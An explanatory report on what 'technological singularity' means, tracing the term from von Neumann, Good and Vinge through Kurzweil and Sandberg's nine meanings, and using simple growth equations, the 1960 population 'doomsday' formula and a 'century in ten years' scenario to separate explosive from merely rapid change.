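# What a technological singularity is, and how it differs from rapid change

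## What do people mean by a technological singularity?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical time when technological progress becomes so fast, and changes so much, that human life afterwards has little in common with human life before. In most versions the cause is superintelligence, an artificial or enhanced mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Most versions also rely on a feedback loop, in which the output of a process speeds up the process. For example, better tools help people build better tools, or cleverer machines design cleverer machines. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and mathematicians, novelists, economists and philosophers have since used the word for several events that need not happen together.

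The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. As x shrinks towards zero, the function 1/x grows, from 10 when x is 0.1 to 1,000 when x is 0.001, but at zero it has no value. Mathematicians call zero a singularity of the function because the formula works at every nearby point but fails there. Physicists use the word similarly. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives an infinite density at the centre of a black hole, and most physicists take this to mean that the theory stops applying there and that a better one would describe what really exists.

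Anders Sandberg complains in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that the name makes people assume a technological singularity involves a mathematical one, so they ignore the idea as unphysical. Hardly anyone believes that a technological singularity would involve anything infinite. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who did most to spread the term, explained in 1998 that he had meant it as a metaphor for "a place where a smooth simple model fails". He granted that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness.

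### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest use that Vinge knew of was by John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, and it is known only second hand. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live in *John von Neumann*, a memorial article published in 1958, the year after von Neumann died. In Ulam's paraphrase, the acceleration gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. This one sentence is thin evidence for what von Neumann thought, and its exact wording deserves little weight, because Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline.

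Von Neumann's word "essential" may have been a mathematical reference. In the mathematics of complex numbers, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function behaves erratically, coming arbitrarily close to every possible value. The function 1/x, by contrast, simply grows without limit in size as x nears zero. Von Neumann certainly knew the term, and if he chose it on purpose, he had erratic behaviour in mind more than growth without limit. But "essential" is also an ordinary English word, and his sentence doesn't show which sense he meant. In either case, he was describing accelerating change in technology generally and in the way people live, not thinking machines.

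In a 1965 passage that both Sandberg and Vinge quote, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

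Good defines the machine as better than every human at designing machines, so it can improve on the human design that produced it. That is the first turn of the loop. An explosion needs many turns, and for that each improvement must make the next one easier by more than the remaining problems get harder. Good's definition doesn't establish this, so "unquestionably" was too strong. He also used the word "explosion", and he was describing a single technology improving itself.

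Vinge combined Good's idea of a superintelligent machine with von Neumann's term, "singularity". He began speaking about the idea in the 1980s, according to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). In a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, because people before the transition could not see past it. He set out the idea in full in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four possible routes: computers that become "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of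 the human intellect. He expected such minds to speed up progress, including progress towards still more intelligent minds. He called the event a singularity because people would have to discard their old models at that point.

Vinge read von Neumann as talking about normal progress, but wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without superhumanity, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Later in the same essay, however, he said the essence was the "intellectual runaway" in which minds build better minds. By 1998 he claimed only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He now called extremely fast progress "just a plausible side effect". Within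 five years, Vinge, whom most others cite for the definition, had gone from treating the runaway, or at least its speed, as the essence to treating it as a side effect.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the word to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) summarises the argument that technological development is still accelerating and that exponential trends in several high-tech fields point to a singularity before the middle of this century. LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, gives Kurzweil's date as 2045. For Kurzweil, the singularity is a period of very fast, very deep change on a curve that he traces back through the history of technology into biological evolution. Vinge had also used a trend, in computer hardware, to date the event, but he expected the old models to fail once it arrived, while a curve of Kurzweil's kind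 continues past it.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

The variety of meanings had become a problem well before Kurzweil's book. In 1998 Hanson, an economist, invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's concept, hoping for a focused debate, and thirteen did. Partway through, he complained on a mailing list, in a message that Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) quoted back to him, that many people saw big, fast change coming but few seemed to agree on what it was or why they expected it. Sandberg, who took part in that exchange, later listed the meanings he had found in the literature, with some of the people who hold them.

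| Meaning | What happens | Proponents Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of new and better technology | Flake |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
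| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates minds smarter than human ones | Singularity Institute |
| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vernor Vinge |
| F. Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance from humans to their successors | Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Heylighen |
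| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both the payoffs and the instability, until a crisis changes the dynamics | Sornette, West |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and begins to slow | Extropian FAQ, T. Modis |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time | Few, if any |

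The same author often uses several of these meanings together, and Sandberg complains that writers then treat them as one thing, though they can differ sharply. An inflexion point (H) is the end of acceleration, which is nearly the opposite of what Kurzweil has in mind. Superintelligence (D) does not require acceleration. Sandberg shows this with a toy model in which human intelligence stays at a constant level X, while machine intelligence starts at a low level a and grows by a fixed amount b each year, so that Y = a + bt. Y eventually passes X, and the machines become superintelligent without an explosion. Human observers may still think they see one, because people notice small differences in ability near their own level but hardly notice them far below it. The machines would seem to stand still for years and then shoot past.

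Sandberg adds some differences that apply to the whole list. A singularity might be local, as when one machine or a small group pulls far ahead, or it might be a broad change in the world economy. It might happen on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. Writers also disagree about whether the interesting thing is the moment itself, its uniqueness in history, or the long trend leading up to it.

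### Three attempts to sort the meanings

Bostrom had already separated three claims that people were conflating in his contribution to the 1998 exchange. Verticality is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that somebody will create minds well beyond the human level. Unpredictability is the claim that people can now foresee next to nothing beyond a certain point. Bostrom remarked that Vinge seemed to believe all three, but that it was not clear whether all three belonged to the definition.

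Bostrom had already sorted the claims about a singularity. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist and co-founder of the Singularity Institute, sorted the arguments into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The Accelerating Change school holds that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives, and that this is too little because technological change feeds on itself. Its strong claim is that the change also follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

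Yudkowsky attributes the Event Horizon school to Vinge. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a future with better brains will differ in kind from the past. In its strong form, the view is that nobody can predict that future at all. Anyone who could predict a chess computer's moves, for example, would have to play as well as the computer.

The Intelligence Explosion school holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process reaches superintelligence before it meets a physical limit.

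Yudkowsky argued that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will be like in 2099. The forecast contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim by trying to predict what a superhuman mind would do. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, which holds that progress after such minds arrive would run at the speed of electronics and outpace the old curve. A person can therefore consistently hold a mixture of the three schools, but not the strong form of each.

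A third grouping requires all the features together. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) describe the singularity in *Singularity Hypotheses* as an event or phase that will radically change human civilization, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of this century. They trace it to accelerating progress in artificial intelligence, robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Amnon Eden later argued that the careful accounts share three characteristics: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration closely matches Bostrom's verticality, but discontinuity matches unpredictability less closely, since someone might still foresee a sharp break with the past.

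### A working definition

All three groupings include fast growth and superhuman minds, but none has a separate category for technologies advancing one another. Yet that idea runs through much of the literature. It is Sandberg's meaning B, the core claim of Accelerating Change, and the most likely reason Eden and colleagues list four technologies. To include it, this report from here on uses "technological singularity" to mean an interaction of technological breakthroughs that is mutually reinforcing, explosive and unpredictable in its effects, except when discussing a particular author's meaning.

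No single author uses this wording, which combines parts from several. The closest is a sentence in *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, about the expectation that accelerating advances will bring social, economic and biological changes that could "converge" in one great transformation. But in that sentence the changes converge, and the breakthroughs behind them need not have helped each other.

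The definition sets three conditions, each supported by different people. *Interaction* means that a breakthrough in one area makes breakthroughs elsewhere easier or quicker, and that the first area gets some of the benefit back. Sandberg lists Flake as holding this view, and Kurzweil holds it too, since he thinks each stage of progress supplies the methods for the next. Good and Vinge are harder to place. Good describes a clear feedback loop, but it involves only one technology. His scenario meets the condition if each generation of machine counts as a new breakthrough. If "breakthroughs" must mean different technologies, it meets the condition only once his machines begin to transform other fields and benefit from them in turn.

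*Explosion* means that the feedback loops produce enough improvement to keep progress accelerating on its own. This is the central idea for Good and Yudkowsky. For Vinge it was at least half of the idea in 1993, but by 1998 he no longer required it. Kurzweil accepts a version with steady exponential trends whose rate itself rises over time.

*Unpredictability* means that forecasts made beforehand carry little or no information about what follows. Vinge is the main source for this meaning. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, written by a futurist group, also includes inherent unpredictability in its definition, and points out that people can expect profound changes without knowing what they will be. Von Neumann is a doubtful source for this meaning, since Ulam's sentence is about human affairs being unable to continue as before, not about whether anyone can predict how they will continue.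 Bostrom thought it unfortunate that people had included unpredictability in the definition.

Yudkowsky's warning about conflicting strong claims does not rule out this combination. The definition takes from Accelerating Change the idea that technologies advance one another, but leaves out the smooth curve that makes forecasting easy. It also leaves out superintelligence, which is a drawback because Good, Vinge and Eden all put superhuman minds at the centre. Vinge would not call runaway progress in machines and medicines a singularity unless such a mind had driven it. The advantage is that the definition does not decide in advance which technology matters, so superintelligence is one possible cause of a singularity and has to be argued for.

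Yudkowsky dismissed the inflexion-point version because it was only a definition, with no premises and no conclusion, and he wanted to know what would follow if it were true. The three conditions are also only a definition so far. They become a thesis only when somebody argues that real technologies interact strongly enough to explode, and that the explosion would make prediction impossible.

### Bostrom's puzzle

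Suppose superintelligence arrives and progress becomes extremely fast, but the results are about as foreseeable as those of earlier technologies. Bostrom asked in 1998 whether we should then say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. He called the question purely verbal, but still wanted an answer so that people would not misunderstand each other.

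The answers differ. Kurzweil's readers would say that the singularity had come more or less on schedule. By the three conditions above it had not, because one of them was not met. By Vinge's two points of 1998 it had not come either, at least if progress had stayed as easy to understand as before. But by those same points it would have come in the opposite case, where progress becomes strange without becoming especially fast. Hanson lost patience with this and concluded, in a message that Michael Lorrey (1998) quoted in his reply, that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

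Many people who work on AI have since stopped using the word. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, notes that writers have used "singularity" inconsistently and that researchers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) no longer use it much. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sets aside the "miscellaneous notions" that go by that name. Narrower terms have replaced it. "Intelligence explosion" keeps Good's meaning, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides it by what AI has to improve: software alone, software and chip technology, or those two and chip production as well. A "hard takeoff" is a sudden transition to superintelligence, and a "soft takeoff" is a gradual one. With these terms, we can describe Bostrom's imaginary case as an intelligence explosion, perhaps with a hard takeoff, whose consequences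 people foresaw tolerably well, without deciding whether it was a singularity.

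## Can change be very fast without being a singularity?

Change can be extremely fast without being explosive, because the explosion condition concerns how the speed itself changes. One short equation separates the cases. Sandberg takes it from the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who used it to describe the growth of knowledge:

x' = g·x^φ

Here x is whatever grows, x' is the amount it gains in a year, and g is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly the existing amount of x helps to produce more of it. If g is 0.03 a year and x starts at 1, x initially grows at 3 per cent a year whatever the value of φ. The growth rates for different values of φ differ only later.

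| φ | x after t years | First three doublings, in years | x after 30 years | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | (1 + 0.015t)² | 27.6, 39.1, 55.2 | 2.1 | Growth continues at an ever lower percentage rate |
| 1 | e^(0.03t) | 23.1, 23.1, 23.1 | 2.5 | Growth continues at 3 per cent |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.03t) | 16.7, 8.3, 4.2 | 10 | The formula reaches infinity after 33.3 years |

With φ below 1, the stock helps, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With φ equal to 1, growth is exponential, so the percentage growth rate and the doubling time are constant. With φ above 1, growth is hyperbolic. When φ is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 33.3 years. At year 33, x is 100, and four months later the formula has no value. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity.

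No date on the exponential curve is special, however fast the growth is. The point where a graph of it seems to take off depends on the scale of the axes. If g rises to 0.7, x doubles every year and grows a thousandfold in a decade. Life under such growth might be bewildering, but each year would bring the same doubling as the year before. A useful test for explosion is therefore whether the doubling time gets shorter.

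It can be hard to tell from a historical record whether growth is exponential or will reach infinity in a finite time. If φ is 1.1, the formula reaches infinity after 333 years, and its first two doublings take 22.3 and 20.8 years. In rough data, few people could distinguish those from exponential growth with two doublings of 23.1 years each.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's curve rises faster than an exponential but more slowly than a hyperbola. *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2004) starts from evolution, in which the more capable methods of one stage help to create the next, so each epoch moves faster than the last. Evolution produced humans, who created technology and now use it to make better technology. Kurzweil adds a second feedback loop, in which people put more resources into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

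*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the mathematical version of Kurzweil's argument. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a given sum of money buys. Kurzweil first assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate, W', proportional to V. Together these give W' = c·W, which is exponential growth (the φ = 1 case). He then adds N, the resources people devote to computing, which he also assumes grow exponentially. W' is now proportional to N times W, so the percentage growth rate of knowledge rises exponentially. Knowledge therefore follows a double exponential, a curve whose exponent itself grows exponentially.

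In the worked example, the growth rate starts at 3 per cent and itself rises by 3 per cent a year. The first three doublings take 17.6, 11.4 and 8.5 years. After a century x is nearly 200 million, against 20 for the plain exponential. Kurzweil's curve therefore meets the test of shortening doublings but is finite at every date, so growth can be explosive without a finite-time singularity.

It also means that Kurzweil cannot date a singularity from the curve alone. His evidence is that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it, and every year by 2005. Extending that trend, he expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023, and that of the whole human race around 2049. Both dates mark where the curve crosses a threshold based on his estimate of the brain's capacity, and the curve itself doesn't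 change there. The dates depend much more on whether the doublings continue than on that estimate, because at one doubling a year, a brain that needed a thousand times more computing power would delay the crossing by only about ten years.

Kurzweil had considered formulas that reach infinity but rejected them, because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because he thought the data fitted a double exponential. He also argued for this milder curve from the way networks gain value. He assumed that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of its size, so doubling the number of users makes it more valuable to each of them, but less than twice as valuable. This logarithmic boost also leads to a double exponential.

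A small change to a growth formula can turn very fast growth into a singularity. In the worked example, a growth rate of 0.03 times (1 + ln x) gives the double exponential above. Replacing ln x with its square makes the formula reach infinity after 52 years. Nobody could tell from a century of rough data which formula was right.

Sandberg questions another assumption, that computing resources grow independently of knowledge. Better technology presumably makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can spend more on computers. Sandberg argues that any such feedback from knowledge to resources would bring back the finite-time singularity, but this claim is too strong. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, shows that a growth rate proportional to the logarithm of the level produces a double exponential, so Kurzweil's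 result would still hold if the feedback were weak enough. But if resources rose in proportion to knowledge, or even to its square root, the formula would reach infinity in a finite time.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a constant rate, computer speed grows exponentially. If computers produce the knowledge themselves, at a rate proportional to their speed, then in the model their speed reaches infinity at a finite date. According to Sandberg, Moravec thought the multiplying assumption much too optimistic, but found that several weaker assumptions gave the same result.

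### Nordmann's objection to extending the curve

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, doubts the accelerating trend that all of this assumes. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and computers, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent during her life. Nordmann was born in 1956, and by 2008 the main changes he could point to in his own lifetime were information technology and the contraceptive pill and other reproductive medicine. He accepts that productivity rose steeply after about 1750, but he credits this to capitalism, which created new markets and divided labour ever more finely, and he does not think that economic growth measures technological progress.

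One reader who commented below the article had set out to agree with him but ended up with a long list of changes since about 1957, including container shipping, heart pacemakers, medical scanners and email. Another pointed out that the comparison depends on which inventions someone selects. That is true, and it also weakens Kurzweil's argument, which relies on lists of milestones too. Sandberg warns that recent events seem more dramatic and leave more records. He cites the forecaster Theodore Modis, who collected a set of evolutionary turning points and found that an S-shaped curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil plotted the same turning points and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade.

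Nordmann's second objection is that even if technology had accelerated, the pattern might not continue. Moore's law is a poor model for other fields. It held partly because the chip industry adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to keep to it. Engineers always expected to reach physical limits. Nordmann thinks enthusiasts ignore those limits and apply the curve to biology and the brain.

Nordmann gives the example of people sending signals from their brains to a computer. They managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and some forecasters inferred that the method would be as fast as speech by 2020. Two measurements are too few to support that forecast, since a straight line through them gives 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters, while an exponential curve gives 1.4 million bits. Neither calculation accounts for the intense concentration that the user needed for every bit,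 which Nordmann considers the real obstacle.

Kurzweil's answer to the problem of limits is that each way of making computers improves until it has exhausted its potential, and then a new one replaces it. A series of S-curves can therefore add up to a long exponential. The trend could survive the limits of silicon chips this way, but only if a successor arrives in time on every occasion. Successors have arrived before, but this is again a past pattern that may not continue.

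The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that Kurzweil's law becomes absurd if taken literally. On Kurzweil's figures, the progress of the whole twentieth century would take twenty years at the speed of the year 2000, the next such step would take fourteen years, and the one after that seven. If the steps kept halving, the fourteen-year step and all those after it would fit within 28 years, which is a finite-time singularity. But under Kurzweil's rule the rate of progress doubles every decade, so steps of this size take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They shrink more and more slowly, and their total has no limit. This arithmetic does not answer Bess's complaint that such growth could not last in practice.

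The reader who answered Nordmann with a long list of changes also made a better defence. He wrote that a history of acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity. The question is whether people can build an AI that improves itself. Good did not mention a historical curve in his argument for an intelligence explosion, so Nordmann's objection weakens Kurzweil's dates far more than it weakens Good's scenario.

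In Kendiukhov's model, past growth would be a misleading guide to the future. While human engineers design AI, their constant ability sets the pace, and AI improves exponentially. Once AI matches them, it takes over the design, its own rising ability sets the pace, and φ changes from 1 to 2. Suppose that AI doubles in power every 18 months and starts at a hundredth of the engineers' level. It catches up after ten years, and the formula reaches infinity just over two years later. For the first ten years, anyone measuring AI would have seen ordinary exponential growth. Kendiukhov offers these numbers only as an illustration, and they can't be more than that because he uses processor speed as the measure of intelligence. But if φ can change in this way, a steady trend before the change is not evidence against an explosion afterwards.

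### The population formula that ended on 13 November 2026

The most famous hyperbolic forecast was about world population. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula in *Science* under which the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

In most animal populations, crowding slows growth, because more animals compete for the same food. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that humans might be different. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might find better ways to feed and protect itself, and grow faster as a result. (The economist Michael Kremer later gave this loop between population and technology an economic form.) Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes their equation as dN/dt = a·N^(1+k), with k close to 1. This is the growth equation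 with φ close to 2. Its solution, with t as the year, is

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is nearly the same as dividing 179 billion by the number of years left. Each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. The three authors fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and the estimates typically deviated from it by about 7 per cent. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the final date to within 300 years from the evidence available in his day, and Napoleon to within 30.

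The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact date was a joke and that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fit had a margin of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster and his colleagues were serious about the danger of population growth, however. They wrote that people's great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* recounts that they proposed halving the birth rate.

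The table compares the formula with population figures from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001). For 2024, it uses the United Nations estimate given by IBTimes UK.

| Year | Formula, in billions | Estimated population, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| 1804 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
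| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

The formula fits the first row poorly. Von Foerster and his colleagues evidently used lower estimates of the ancient population, so the claim that the curve fitted two thousand years of history depends on poorly known figures. From 1804 to 1987 the formula fits fairly well, though the real population was consistently higher than it predicted. As late as 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

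By then the forecast had already failed on the most important measure, the growth rate. A hyperbola needs the percentage growth rate to keep rising, and the real rate had stopped rising. Johansen and Sornette put the peak at 2.1 per cent a year in 1970, while IBTimes UK puts it at about 2.3 per cent in 1963. The population had been above the curve, so it did not fall below it until about 1993. That is why some accounts say the formula worked until about 1970 and others say twenty years longer.

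Population and technology did grow together, and technology let more children survive, but the loop broke because people then chose to have fewer children. IBTimes UK lists contraception, women's education and employment, and the move to cities among the causes. When the date arrived, the world's population was a little over 8 billion and still growing, but its growth rate had been falling for more than half a century. The United Nations projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and decline slightly by 2100.

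### What an infinite date can tell us

The formula had to fail by 2017, when it implied growth of 10 per cent a year, faster than any human population could grow by having children. Some economists conclude that models of this kind are wrong from the start. Sandberg reports that Hakenes and Irmen ruled out φ above 1 because it makes knowledge infinite at a future date, and φ below 1 because it makes knowledge start from nothing at a past date (67 years before the example begins, when φ = ½). This left only φ = 1, which gives exponential growth.

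Sandberg objects that a growth model doesn't need to hold for all time, just as a theory of gravity doesn't need to hold everywhere. He would judge a growth model by how well it fits the past and present. If the model reaches infinity at some date, he would take that as a sign that something it leaves out, such as a shortage of resources, a biological limit or a new kind of growth, will take over before then.

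Johansen and Sornette hold the same view, and found that world economic output and several stock-market indices, like population, had grown faster than exponentially. They argued that a mathematical singularity never occurs in reality, because real systems have friction and a finite size, which round off the spike in the formula. They took it to signal "a fundamental and abrupt change of regime" instead, as when water freezes. They put the date at 2052, give or take ten years. The population growth rate had peaked some eighty years before that, a gap of only about 4 per cent of the two-thousand-year record, and they took the peak as a sign that the change had already begun.

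Their date is much less certain than the general idea. When they fixed it at 2030, 2040 or 2050, the curve matched the acceleration in population each time. When they let the fit determine the date, the result was 2078. They got 2052 only after adding oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, and a formula with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits better. The curve itself is also in dispute, since Hanson found that a short sequence of growth modes, each with a roughly steady growth rate, described the history of world output better than a hyperbola did.

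"Change of regime" can also make a forecast impossible to disprove, because a rising growth rate can be read as the singularity approaching and a falling one as the transition beginning. Treating the date as a deadline makes the claim firmer. Growth with φ above 1 must end before the date at which the formula reaches infinity, but the formula can't be used to predict how much sooner it will end or what will replace it. Population growth of this kind ended quietly, about 56 years early. A similar formula for technology would imply that its acceleration had to stop by a certain date, which is compatible with either a transformed world or an ordinary slowdown.

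### Slow processes can also end an era

Hyperbolic growth can be very slow for most of its history. By Johansen and Sornette's figures, the world's population took more than 1,600 years to double from 300 million to 600 million. Anyone living then would have seen almost no growth, although those centuries are part of the same accelerating curve as the population boom of the 1960s. So the speed of growth at a given moment doesn't show whether the growth is hyperbolic.

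A process that never accelerates can also overturn the existing order. In Sandberg's linear takeover, a toy model, machine intelligence rises by a fixed amount each year until it passes a constant human level. If the human level is 100 and machines start at 10 and gain 1 a year, they draw level after 90 years. Their percentage growth rate falls throughout, from 10 per cent a year at the start to 1 per cent at the crossing. But if people give each job to whichever does it better, human or machine, the work goes to humans just before the crossing and to machines just after it.

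Sandberg finds the same pattern in an economic model by Hanson. At first, computers complement human workers and raise the demand for skilled ones. Computers get steadily cheaper until they can replace the workers, and from then on wages fall along with computer prices. The switch could take only a few years, even if the technology itself doesn't advance any faster.

Whether this counts as a singularity depends on the definition. Kendiukhov distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it reaches infinity in a finite time. He notes that linear growth is enough for the weak kind. A linear takeover could be the most important event in human history, but it is not a singularity by the three conditions used here, because machines pass us without an explosion and without different breakthroughs reinforcing one another.

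### A century of progress in ten years

Conversely, change can be very fast without being explosive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) asks readers to imagine everything people discovered, invented and fought over between 1925 and 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, astronauts land on the moon in mid-1929, and about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

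MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology would accelerate while human brains, conversations and official timetables stayed much as they are. If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts, the same history would just happen faster. The two also suggest picturing the century at its normal length, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that if the decision had been due within 24 hours, the government would probably have chosen a different and riskier course.

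Slow institutions are already easy to find. In the United States, a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this may have been partly because the regulator must give 15 days' notice of such meetings. At ten times the speed of change, a one-month delay would do as much harm as a ten-month delay does now.

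They think a speed-up of this size is likely. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while by their estimate the total thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once AI contributes about as much as people do, the combined effort would grow at a rate closer to AI's. They expect progress to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science advancing quickly and drug development held back by slow experiments.

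A tenfold speed-up does not have to be explosive. Growth of 3 per cent a year multiplies x by 20 in a century, and growth of 30 per cent does so in a decade. In both cases φ can be 1 and the doubling time can stay constant, at 23 years in the first and 2.3 years in the second. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect feedback loops, but the problems they describe would arise without one, because technology would still change faster than people could make decisions about it.

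People can study that gap in advance, and MacAskill and Moorhouse spend much of the paper trying to do so. They list the problems they expect, such as new weapons, seizures of power by whoever controls the best AI, and disputes over the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. Then they ask which problems people could leave to later AI systems and which need work now. Their proposals include spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies, and starting early on laws for digital minds.

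The thought experiment makes this look easier than it would be, because it replays a century whose events we already know. Someone in 1925 could have worked out that faster change would leave governments less time to think, but couldn't have confidently listed the atomic bomb as something to prepare for, since physicists didn't discover fission until 1938. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by including "unknown unknowns" among their challenges. A government can still prepare for these in general ways, such as by shortening the notice required for emergency meetings.

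## How can separate technologies set off an explosion together?

Separate technologies can set off an explosion if each one speeds up the growth of the others enough. For example, faster computers can run better chip-design software, which helps engineers build even faster computers. This kind of link is called a coupling. A strong enough coupling can make the growth of two ordinary technologies explosive. A weaker one may only keep them growing exponentially, or may not stop them from slowing down.

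Let x measure the quality of computers and y the quality of the design software, and let both start at 1. Suppose that better software raises the percentage growth rate of computers:

x' = 0.03·x·y

If nobody improves the software, y stays at 1 and computers improve exponentially, by 3 per cent a year. Suppose computers help software in the same way, so that y' = 0.03·x·y. Both start at 1 and gain the same amount each year, so they stay equal, and each follows x' = 0.03·x². This is the growth equation with φ = 2, which reaches infinity after 33.3 years. In the first year, growth is about 3 per cent in both cases.

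Starting one technology at a lower level delays the explosion but does not prevent it. If the software starts at 0.1 instead of 1, computers improve by only 0.3 per cent in the first year, and after 50 years they are 47 per cent better than at the start. The formula still reaches infinity, after 85 years. Someone who studied only computers for those first 50 years would have had little reason to expect the explosion.

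With a weaker coupling, such as x' = 0.03·y and y' = 0.03·x, each technology still depends on the other, but both grow at a steady 3 per cent for ever. If both technologies double, their yearly gains also double, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. With x' = 0.03·x·y, the gain would quadruple, so the growth rate would rise.

In the table below, y always follows the mirror image of the equation for x, and both start at 1.

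| Equation for x | If y stays at 1 | If both grow |
|---|---|---|
| x' = 0.03·y | x gains 0.03 a year | Steady growth of 3 per cent |
| x' = 0.03·x^0.4·y^0.4 | The growth rate falls | The growth rate still falls |
| x' = 0.03·x^0.5·y^0.5 | The growth rate falls | Steady growth of 3 per cent |
| x' = 0.03·x^0.6·y^0.6 | The growth rate falls | Infinite after 167 years |
| x' = 0.03·x·y | Steady growth of 3 per cent | Infinite after 33 years |

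With these mirror-image equations, the pair explodes if the two exponents add up to more than 1. In the fourth row, neither technology could sustain even a steady growth rate alone, but together they explode, so a search for a single explosive technology would miss this case.

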